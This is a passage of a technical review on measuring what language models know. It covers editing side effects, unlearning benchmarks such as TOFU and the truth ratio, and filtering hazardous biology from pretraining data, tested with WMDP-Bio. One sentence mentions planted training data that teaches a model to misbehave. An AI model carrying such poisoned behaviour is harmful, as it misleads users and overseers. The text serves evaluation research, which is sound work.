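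The type of score can also change which editor seems best. Pohl and colleagues compared MEMIT with an editor that simply puts the new fact in the prompt. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT scored higher on whether the new answer was more probable than the old one (86.6% to 79.4%). It scored lower on token accuracy (31.2% to 39.1%) and on answers the model wrote itself (46.2% to 51.1%). Making the new answer more probable than the old one did not make it the model's most probable answer overall.

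Answer probability excludes errors in choosing tokens, and a score that ends with the answer also excludes errors in stopping. But the probability is the output of the entire model after one prompt, so it doesn't isolate storage. Work by Hase and colleagues suggests that an edit can change this output without changing the part of the model where the old fact is stored.

### Side effects on neighbouring facts

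An edit can succeed on its own prompt and still damage other knowledge, especially when edits accumulate. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive ROME edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, the model correctly answered only 0.1% of questions about the edited facts and 0.1% of unrelated questions.

Smaller side effects are harder to measure. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined the usual tests on unrelated facts. On ZsRE, the answers of an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference answers for only about 33% of the questions, so a test of whether an edit preserved the reference answers mostly covers facts the model never had. On the remaining questions, the model still achieved a token accuracy of 37.6%, partly because some tokens follow from others whatever the question is. For example, "Institute of Technology"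 is likely after "Massachusetts".

An edit can also pass many of the comparisons in CounterFact's neighbourhood score without preserving any knowledge of the neighbouring fact. Among questions where the unedited model's answer disagreed with the reference, the model still gave the reference answer a higher probability than the alternative 81.2% of the time.

The neighbourhood score is also insensitive. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and weakened its protection of other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. The neighbourhood score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. Over the same range, the share of prompts for which the edited and original models had the same most probable next token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

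They propose comparing the model with its earlier self instead of with reference answers. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w P_{\text{before}}(w \mid q)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid q)}{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid q)}.$$

The logarithm is the probability shift of token $w$ with its sign reversed, so the divergence averages these reversed shifts, weighted by each token's probability before the edit. It is zero if nothing changed, and it rose steadily from 0.015 to 0.552 as the protection weakened. It also differed between editors that had similar neighbourhood scores. AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored 87.2% and 87.7% on neighbours, but their divergences were 0.63 and 0.43.

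These measures also register harmless changes of phrasing. They cover only the first token after the question, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Harder prompts also make the test more sensitive. CounterFact+, from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, the model has to complete a prompt about the Louvre's location right after the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

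The change in the margin would show both the size and the direction of a side effect. Suppose that after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the probability of "Paris" as the Louvre's location falls from 0.60 to 0.20, while "Rome" rises from 0.01 to 0.10. CounterFact would record no damage, because "Paris" is still ahead. But the margin has fallen from 4.09 to 0.69, so "Paris" has lost most of its lead over "Rome".

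## Making a model forget invented authors

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, perhaps because someone has asked a company to delete their personal records. Model editing replaces one answer with another, so researchers know which answer should become more probable. In unlearning, the old answers should become less probable, but it is less clear by how much, or which other answers should become more probable.

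Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this question easier to study in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the people a model had to forget. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The questions about those authors form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set.

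Invented facts can be easy to guess. In a trial version, GPT-4 chose the details itself. It gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles, so a model could have guessed many of the answers without reading about the authors. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the titles from real books.

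### The probability score and the truth ratio

TOFU's probability score is the length-normalised log-probability turned back into a probability:

$$\text{probability score} = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer from the training data and $n$ is its length in tokens.

The answers are full sentences, so the score covers much more than the fact. When asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the model should reply that she "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Fine-tuning on this sentence raises the probability of its exact wording, including words like "predominantly". TOFU's second score, the truth ratio, therefore uses a paraphrase that the model has not seen, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction". It compares this with five wrong answers in the same form, such as one that ends in "Romance":

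$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(b_i \mid q)^{1/|b_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

The paraphrase is $\tilde{a}$, the wrong answers are $b_1$ to $b_5$, and the vertical bars stand for length in tokens. A low ratio means the model favours the correct answer. The negative logarithm of the ratio is a margin between length-normalised scores, but it uses the average of five wrong answers instead of just one.

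Length normalisation makes the ratio hard to interpret on its own, because the right and wrong sentences share most of their words. Suppose both sentences have 12 tokens and differ only in the genre, and the model assigns "Historical Fiction" 100 times the probability of "Romance". The ratio is then $100^{-1/12}$, or 0.68. Someone who expected a knowledgeable model to score close to zero could mistake this for a sign of forgetting.

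### Comparison with a model that never saw the authors

To interpret the ratios, Maini and colleagues trained a reference model by fine-tuning the same base model on only the retain set, so it never saw the authors that the other model had to forget. This took little compute because the invented authors appeared only in the fine-tuning data, which consisted of a few thousand short texts.

They then calculated the truth ratio of every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of ratios through the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

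$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{reference}}(r) \right|,$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$. TOFU's measure of forgetting is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Before any unlearning, with 20 authors in the forget set, the p-value for Llama was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so the test could easily distinguish a model that had read about the authors from one that had not. When Maini and colleagues compared Llama and Phi after training both on the same retain set, and tested them on that set, the p-value was 0.90. The ratios were similar even though the models were different.

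They did not use the raw probability for this test because two models that have never seen the data can still give it different probabilities. Training the reference model twice with different random seeds would be enough to cause this.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and with 2 authors the test uses just 40 questions. The test also pools all the questions, so a model that remembered one author and gave unnaturally low probabilities to answers about another could, in principle, produce the same overall distribution as the reference model.

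None of the four unlearning methods in the original study came close to causing such difficulties. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse by adjusting the parameters to lower the log-probability of the answers in the forget set. The others also use the retain set to protect the model's remaining knowledge, and one teaches the model to reply "I do not know". No method reached a p-value of 0.05 when there were 2 authors to forget. Some did with 10 authors, but the models lost much of their other ability, and one ended an answer about an author's plans with "running running running".

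Outside such experiments, a reference model is seldom available. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain that complete retraining is generally infeasible because there is so much training data, and that outside auditors cannot obtain a company's private data. In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) add that a developer who had a retrained model would not need unlearning, since that model would already meet the request. Many studies therefore measure only how much less likely the model has become to give the old answers.

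### Gibberish and leaks at low probability

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give two examples of what a low score can fail to show. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and then made it forget 20 authors.

After gradient ascent, researchers asked the model what Takashi Nakamura's parents did for a living. The original answer was that his father is a mechanic and his mother a florist, but the model replied with the word "always", repeated hundreds of times. A model that had never read about Nakamura would write an ordinary sentence with a wrong guess in it. The probability score of the original answer was 0.00, which looks like perfect forgetting, but it fell because the model had lost the ability to answer. It would presumably have fallen for answers about anyone.

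The other example uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method that pushes less on answers whose probability has already dropped. Li and colleagues asked in which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books. The probability score of the original answer, that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience, fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the unlearned model generated the answer "She mainly writes in English."

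The score is an average per token, and each token became about 16 times less likely on average. If the answer has 18 tokens, the whole sentence became more than $10^{21}$ times less likely, but the model still gave the same answer in other words. Much of the fall could have come from the opening, because a model that now starts with "She" gives a low probability to "Hsiao", whatever it goes on to write about the language.

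This example isn't conclusive, because "English" is an easy guess that a reference model might also have made without any knowledge of Hsiao Yun-Hwa. But Li and colleagues also had a language model judge how similar the answers across the forget set were to the originals. Answers from the model unlearned with NPO were considerably closer to the originals than those from a model retrained without the 20 authors, so guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern.

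### How probability moves to related wordings

Holtzman and colleagues had shown that different wordings compete for probability, so when unlearning makes the original answer less likely, other replies become more likely. The replies that gain the most are often paraphrases of the original answer, so the model can retain the fact. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, a term they borrow from research on fine-tuning.

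The arithmetic of gradient ascent explains why. A model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. In a simplified version in which training changes the scores directly, one step of size $\eta$ against the token $y$ has these effects:

$$z_y \to z_y - \eta(1 - p_y), \qquad z_v \to z_v + \eta\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

The logit of each other token rises in proportion to the token's current probability. Suppose the reply about Hsiao Yun-Hwa begins with "Hsiao" with probability 0.90, "She" with 0.08 and "Unfortunately" with 0.02. After one large step, with $\eta = 10$, "Hsiao" falls to 0.62, "She" rises by a factor of about 4 to 0.33, and "Unfortunately" rises by a factor of about 2 to 0.05. The most likely alternative gains the most, and in a model that knows the fact, that alternative is usually another way of stating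 the fact.

Li and colleagues tested the explanation by collecting many different replies from the model before unlearning and sorting them by probability. The most probable fifth were also the closest in meaning to the original answers. They then tracked the log-probability of each group during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both made the most probable alternatives more probable at first. Under gradient ascent, the probability of these alternatives later collapsed along with the model, while under NPO it stayed high.

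Their remedy is to suppress the model's own likely replies along with the original answer. In a comparison on the same model, the best version of this method had a combined score for forgetting and general usefulness of 0.61, against 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the reference model. NPO and the reference model both scored 0.58 on the forgetting part, so the standard scores did not reflect the difference the judge found between their answers.

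The remedy could also overcorrect. A model that never read about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would probably give "English" a fairly high probability. Training that suppresses every likely reply would push "English" below that level, so the model would differ from the reference model in the opposite direction.

### Testing the scores themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how often 12 scores mislead, using models whose training they controlled. They trained 30 models on data that included the facts about TOFU's 20 authors, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They made the test harder by presenting the facts as biographies as well as questions and answers.

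A faithful score should be higher for models that have the knowledge than for models that lack it. Dorna and colleagues measured this by the area under the ROC curve. Pairing each model that has the knowledge with each model that lacks it gives 900 pairs, and the area is the share of them in which the model with the knowledge scores higher. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

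| Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.82 |
| Text overlap with the original answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 |

Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly from its beginning. If an answer has ten tokens and the model needs the first four to write the other six, the score is 0.6. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly.

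Raw probability therefore ranked the pair wrongly almost one time in five. Style is a likely reason. A model that learned the facts from biographies may give a low probability to a sentence written like a quiz answer, while a model trained on quiz answers about other people may give the same sentence a high probability.

The bottom row suggests that the truth ratio's advantage comes mainly from comparing the correct answer with wrong ones. The paraphrase score also uses reworded answers but lacks this comparison, and it was the least faithful of the 12, at 0.71 against the truth ratio's 0.95. The wrong answers have the same style as the correct one, so a model's familiarity with the style largely cancels out, as it does in a margin.

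Dorna and colleagues also tested whether a finding of successful unlearning still holds after the model is changed. They used about 400 unlearned models and two kinds of change. The first was quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. It adds no information about the invented authors, so the score should stay much the same. The second was relearning, which briefly trains the model on the forget set again. An unlearned model should then pick up the facts no faster than a reference model that sees them for the first time. The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness, and models that did not count as unlearned under the score being tested.

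The truth ratio scored well under quantisation (0.92 out of 1) but poorly under relearning (0.43). Probability scored 0.60 under quantisation and 0.70 under relearning. Extraction strength had the best combined result, with 0.95 under quantisation and 0.68 under relearning.

If quantisation doubles the probability of an old answer, the score may have been accurate both before and after, because the model's output changed. The score was wrong only as a measure of what the model stored. That error matters much more to someone who wants a person's data permanently removed than to someone who wants to know what the current version will write.

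### The Unlearning Depth Score

In May 2026, Lee, Kim and Jo repeated these tests with 20 scores in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. Probability again had a faithfulness of 0.816 and the truth ratio 0.947. Their own measure, the Unlearning Depth Score, which is based on the model's internal states, had the highest at 0.971.

It uses activation patching, the copying step from causal tracing, but copies states between different models that process the same text. It needs three models, which are the full model that knows the facts, the reference model that never saw them, and the unlearned model. The procedure for each question is as follows:

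1. The researcher marks the words in the answer that carry the fact, such as "historical fiction", and records their log-probability in the full model under teacher forcing.
2. At one layer, the researcher replaces the full model's internal states with those of the reference model, at the positions where the full model predicts these words. The rest of the full model runs as usual.
3. The log-probability of the words usually drops. The average drop per token at layer $l$ is $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$. A large drop means that the full model's states at that layer carry information that the reference model lacks. The researcher ignores layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.
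4. The researcher repeats the copying with the unlearned model's states, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$.
5. The ratio $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is the share of the knowledge that unlearning has erased at that layer.

The score for the question averages these shares, giving more weight to layers with more of the knowledge:

$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l \times \text{share erased}_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}.$$

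Both $\Delta$ terms are probability shifts with the sign reversed, and the intervention temporarily replaces internal states. This measure is therefore also built from log-probabilities of the correct answer, but the evidence comes from a different source. The full model receives the unlearned model's states and can still use the information if those states contain it.

In one example, Lee and colleagues used a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. The words to predict were "historical fiction", and the table gives results for some layers.

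| Layer | Drop with reference model's states | Drop with unlearned model's states | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The depth score for this question was 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still there. At the last layer, layer 15, the reference model's states cut the average probability per token to 18% of its original value, but the unlearned model's states cut it only to 65%.

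After the last layer, only the conversion into probabilities remains, so the final row is close to what the unlearned model would give "historical fiction" if it received the start of the original answer. A probability score limited to those two words would therefore have detected much of the remaining knowledge in this case. The ordinary score covers the whole sentence, while the depth score covers only the important words, compares the model with a reference and uses internal states. None of the other 19 scores in the comparison is simply the output probability of the important words, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.816 to 0.971 comes from using internal states.

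Using internal states is not enough. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two models' internal states, reached only 0.648. The logit lens, which converts the states at each layer directly into word probabilities, reached 0.927, but it scored 80% of the knowledge of "historical fiction" as erased. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information in the middle layers so that direct conversion could not recover it, although the full model's later layers still could.

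Lee and colleagues also applied their measure to models trained on different fractions of the forget set. A model trained on all of it scored 0.002, one trained on 90% scored 0.153, and one trained on half scored 0.496. The model trained on none of it scored 1.000 by definition, because it was the reference.

### A change of formula

Lee and colleagues changed the formula for robustness as well. Let $m$ be a score before quantisation and $m'$ the score afterwards, with higher values meaning more knowledge. They give the earlier formula and their replacement as

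$$Q_{\text{old}} = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right), \qquad Q_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}.$$

The old formula penalises only a rise in text overlap, so it gives the maximum stability score even if overlap falls because quantisation has damaged the model's writing. The new formula penalises a change in either direction. A fall from 0.20 to 0.10 scores 1 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one.

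The new formula also penalises rises less. A score that doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 gets 0.50 under the old formula and 0.67 under the new one. Probability looked fragile in Dorna and colleagues' study, with a score of 0.60 for robustness to quantisation, but stable in Lee and colleagues', with a score of 0.924.

The formula cannot account for all of that difference. A rise that gets $q$ under the old formula gets $2q/(1+q)$ under the new one, which turns 0.60 into 0.75. Averaging over many models cannot push the result above 0.75, because the new formula helps least where $q$ is close to 0 or 1, and any falls in the score lower the average further. The remaining 0.17 or so must come from other differences between the studies, probably the models, since Lee and colleagues tested a different set of 150 unlearned models.

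The combined rankings also changed. In the earlier study, the truth ratio scored 0.73 overall and probability scored 0.72. In the later one, probability scored 0.786 and the truth ratio 0.542, mostly because the truth ratio did so badly after relearning.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) extended this kind of test to models that process images as well as text. Probability was more faithful there (0.924) than the truth ratio (0.814), reversing the earlier order. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions reached only 0.626, which supports the preference for probabilities over counts of right answers. Probability also did well under quantisation (0.928) and fairly well under relearning (0.789). The faithfulness of the probability score can therefore differ from the earlier 0.82. The most faithful of the 13 measures, at 0.991, was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares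 an unlearned model with a reference model.

### Is it enough that the model does not answer?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for too many things. They would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training data. If $D$ is all the training data and $F$ the part to remove, unlearning succeeds when

$$\text{distance}\big(\text{Unlearn}(M_D, F),\ \text{Train}(D \setminus F)\big) \le \tau.$$

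$M_D$ is the original model, and $\text{Train}(D \setminus F)$ is a model trained on everything except $F$. Researchers can choose the distance and the tolerance $\tau$, but they always compare against the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning to make a model refuse a question or to lower the probability of one answer. They would call it suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the aim.

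They mainly argue that a model can stop answering and still differ from the retrained model in important ways. They imagine a company that trains a model on another developer's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, which makes the model better at mathematics in general. If the company later makes the model refuse those problems, it will pass every test on the forget set but keep the skill it gained from the data. Planted training examples that teach a model to misbehave raise the same problem, because the harm lies in the behaviour and not in whether the model can repeat the examples.

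Unlearning can also go too far. A model retrained without the forget set may still answer some questions about it correctly, either by guessing or because the same information appears elsewhere in the permitted data. Forcing an unlearned model's score to zero would therefore move it away from the retrained model, which is the standard. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods, the reference model scored 0.31 on a combined measure where higher means more forgetting, while a method called gradient difference scored 0.97. An unnaturally low probability can be a sign that a model was once trained on the data, and gradient difference also had the worst privacy score, 0.003 out of 1, because the model it produced behaved so differently from the reference model on the forget set.

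For a probability score, the argument implies that the shift from before to after is the wrong quantity to maximise. What matters is the remaining distance to the reference model:

$$\log P_{\text{unlearned}}(a \mid q) - \log P_{\text{reference}}(a \mid q).$$

Suppose a reference model gave the sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa a probability score of 0.15, since much of its wording is predictable. The ideal shift per token would have been log(0.15/0.98), or −1.88, but the actual shift was −2.79. NPO would then have suppressed the original sentence too much, pushing it 0.92 log units per token below the level of a model that had never seen it. It would also have removed too little of the fact, since the model still answered with a paraphrase of it.

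Yoon and colleagues accept that not answering is often all a developer needs. If the only danger is that users might obtain a private address, a model that reliably withholds it solves the problem, though perhaps only temporarily. Lee and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" can keep nearly all of the knowledge. One such model had an average depth score of 0.076 over 361 questions, and nearly half of that erasure came from 21 yes-or-no questions.

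The practical objection is harder to dismiss, because companies cannot retrain a leading model for every deletion request and so can almost never check directly whether they have met the definition. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal stays the same even if it is hard to measure, and that researchers without a retrained model should either justify a substitute or claim only suppression. Their reply settles what researchers should call their results, but not how good the substitutes are.

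Miao and colleagues propose a reference for data introduced during fine-tuning. They start with the original open model, which has never seen the private data. Its scores need correcting because fine-tuning on the retained data also changes how confident a model is about facts it has not seen. They estimate this change by comparing the original and unlearned models on similar questions that neither has trained on. They score only the words that carry the fact. The method requires no retraining, but the correction depends on how well the extra questions represent the forget set.

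When Lee and colleagues left the reference model out of their measure and used only the drops caused by the unlearned model's states, the 150 models ranked almost exactly as before, with a rank correlation of 0.994. A developer could therefore choose the most thorough of several unlearning methods without a reference model. But the developer could not tell from the ranking whether that method had erased enough or too much, because the zero-to-one scale came from the reference model.

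Neither substitute has an obvious counterpart for facts from pretraining, since no earlier open model has learned everything except those facts. Yoon and colleagues suggest using a copy of the model saved before the data appeared, or a smaller model retrained without the data. A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can also filter that material out of the training data, so that no unlearning is needed.

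## Removing a subject from the training data

Filtering a subject out of the training data lets researchers compare models that were pretrained on the subject with models that were not. Studies of unlearning usually lack this comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents on hazardous biology. They then tested the models on that subject with multiple-choice questions and with cloze prompts, and the two formats gave different estimates of the filtered models' knowledge.

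Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter dropped any document containing at least two of 6,178 biological terms. This removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of training and 9% from a shorter final phase. The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored about half of them. On four tests of general ability, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1% and the two filtered models averaged 55.5% and 57.9%, so filtering did not make the models worse overall.

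A low score on biology would be hard to interpret without the unfiltered model for comparison, since a small model might fail the test anyway. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has this problem. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed if they had been included.

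### Guessing from the options

The test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions on harmless knowledge related to hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, presumably because the question writers added details to the correct option to make it clearly right.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data ends before the test came out.

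All three models chose correctly on 405 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179, so they probably relied on many of the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset.

Some of these cues may require knowledge of biology. A biologist who saw the four statements without the question could often pick the true one. The scores support this. On the 405 removed questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, and the filtered models scored only 49.1% and 56.8%. Filtering out biology should not stop a model from picking the longest option, so length alone cannot explain this drop. The researchers probably discarded some evidence of knowledge along with the guessing when they removed these questions.

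WMDP's companion test on cybersecurity has similar cues. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of its questions after unlearning and further training. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy recovered, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is very small, but it suggests that some apparent recovery of knowledge could be a return to guessing from such cues.

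### Scoring each option separately

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn a multiple-choice question into a cloze prompt. Its example is a school science question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The cloze prompt contains only the question, and the researcher scores each of the four words as a possible answer.

O'Brien and colleagues used the length-normalised log-probability for this. For a question $q$ with options $a_1$ to $a_4$, where option $a_i$ has $n_i$ tokens, the model's choice is

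$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i} \frac{1}{n_i}\log P(a_i \mid q).$$

The final score is the share of questions for which this choice is correct. The model processes each option separately, so it cannot compare them to pick the longest or most detailed one.

Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer or those that ask which option is most effective. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to find these and dropped 197, leaving 1,076. They did not remove the questions that models could guess from the options alone, so the cloze set and the robust subset contain different questions.

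The cloze format does not remove cues in the question itself. One of the cybersecurity questions asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and the correct answer is that it sets a maximum length. A model could give that answer a high probability without knowing anything about the program.

### Results in the two formats

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25% in every column.

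| Model | All questions, multiple choice | Robust subset, multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 43.20 | 36.34 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 34.68 | 24.44 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 33.87 | 26.77 |

The filtered models scored about chance on cloze prompts. Two models with other combinations of the filters scored 25.19% and 25.74%. With 1,076 questions, random guessing has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so none of the four results is clearly different from chance. But on the robust subset, the filtered models scored at least about six standard errors above chance and kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing.

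Much of the accuracy the filtered models kept could come from cues that remain in the robust subset. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three larger models had guessed the answer from the options alone. Llama 3.3 had guessed about 696 answers this way, and subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 of the 868 in the robust subset, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. The filtered models' scores of 34% to 35% are close to what Llama 3.3 achieved without seeing the questions. Testing the filtered models on the options alone would show how much of their score comes from such cues.

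They may also have some real knowledge. In a check on labelled text, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, so a few would have remained in the training data.

Scores can rise even when the training text is false. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then added these to the training data. They expected this to suppress knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit cues in the test.

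### Checking for lack of practice

A filter that removes biology text also removes biology exams, so the filtered models might have done worse on multiple-choice questions because they had seen fewer of them, not because they lacked the facts.

To test whether the filtered model lacked practice with multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 more of them. They first applied their list of terms to these examples to avoid teaching the missing biology. If the filtered model had lacked practice, it should have gained more than the unfiltered one. Instead, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% on the robust subset and the filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap between them went from 9.7 to 9.8 points. (The unfiltered model's starting score varies slightly between the paper's experiments.)

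Both models probably already had enough practice, since the final phase of training included 8.4 billion tokens of instructions and exercises, many of them multiple-choice. The extra examples even lowered both models' scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, by two to three points.

The check covers only the multiple-choice format. On cloze prompts, a filtered model could score badly because it has rarely seen the technical words in the options, even if it could work out the answer. A separate test makes it less likely that vocabulary was the main problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could read the terms and use the information. But the prompt also included the options, so this test does not show how unfamiliar words affect a cloze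 score.

### When each format understates knowledge

Even a model that answers multiple-choice questions on a subject well can score lower with cloze prompts. Gu and colleagues compared the two formats for 15 models on ten tests. On the science questions in ARC Challenge, the eight weakest models were near chance with multiple choice but above chance with cloze prompts. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with multiple choice and 69.0% with cloze prompts.

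They also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during training. Its multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze score began improving much earlier. It later did much better on multiple choice, while its cloze score levelled off. Cloze prompts can therefore detect knowledge before a model has learned to handle lettered options, but they underestimate its knowledge afterwards.

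Whether models score higher with multiple choice or cloze prompts also depends on the type of question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight benchmarks in *Models Know Models Best*. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with multiple choice and 40.1% with cloze prompts. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, they averaged 34.4% with multiple choice and 70.8% with cloze prompts. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze scoring suits continuations because models learn by continuing text, while many exam questions require comparing the options. Adding up to ten worked examples to the prompt narrowed these gaps but often did not close them.

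WMDP-Bio consists of exam questions, so its cloze version is hard for any model. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. Gemma 3 4B, another open model, scored almost the same as the unfiltered model on the cloze version (36.15%) but nine points higher on the robust subset (52.42%). Researchers using only cloze prompts would have concluded that the two models knew about the same amount.

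Gu and colleagues recommend testing a model in both formats and reporting the higher score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this rule. The rule is also a cautious way to test for ignorance, because a model should fail in both formats before anyone concludes that it lacks the knowledge. By this standard, the filtered models are not at chance. But their higher score comes from the multiple-choice format, where guessing from the options can inflate the result.

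### What a ranking leaves out

The cloze score in *Deep Ignorance* comes from probabilities, but it depends only on which of four options ranks first. Like other counts of right answers, it can therefore miss large changes in the probability of the correct answer.

A model that scores 25% may still know some of the answers. If the longest option is correct 46% of the time, each of the other three is correct 18% of the time on average. A model that tended to favour shorter options would therefore score below 25% if it knew nothing, and could reach 25% only by knowing some answers.

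In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of educational web pages and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. One method removed whole documents, and another replaced only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder. With either method, the models scored around chance on medical questions in the cloze format. Removing words and phrases still appeared somewhat more effective, but the scores were too close to chance to measure how much more.

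Removing medical words and phrases raised the loss on medical articles more than removing medical documents did. Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model could match the loss of the largest model trained without medical documents using about a thirtieth of the computation that model used. To match the largest model trained without medical words and phrases, it would need less than a seven-thousandth of the computation that model used.

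The models also gave different written answers when asked whether lung cancer can be cured. The model trained without medical documents mentioned chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery. The model trained with the placeholder advised regular "lung cleaning" and keeping the lungs out of sunlight. The first model evidently still had some medical knowledge, even though both kinds of model scored around chance on cloze questions.

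With a continuous score, researchers can also measure how quickly a model learns the missing subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how much medical text a model pretrained on filtered data needed before its loss on new medical articles matched that of an unfiltered model. When they also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to give medical text a low probability during pretraining, it needed over 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

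Loss covers every token in an article, including its phrasing and technical vocabulary, so a model could reduce its loss by learning how medical papers sound without learning which treatment works. Rathi and Radford also warn that loss can make some kinds of filtering look more effective than they are, because this filtering acts directly on what loss measures. They therefore used questions as well.

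The probability of a specific answer is continuous, like loss, but is more closely tied to a fact. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) used such a score, a truth ratio on 200 cloze-style prompts, to test a model that holds knowledge of the Harry Potter books in one part, called a sink. The model scored higher than one retrained without the books when the sink was on, and matched it when the sink was off. As in other studies of unlearning, a match with a retrained model is better evidence of missing knowledge than a score at chance.

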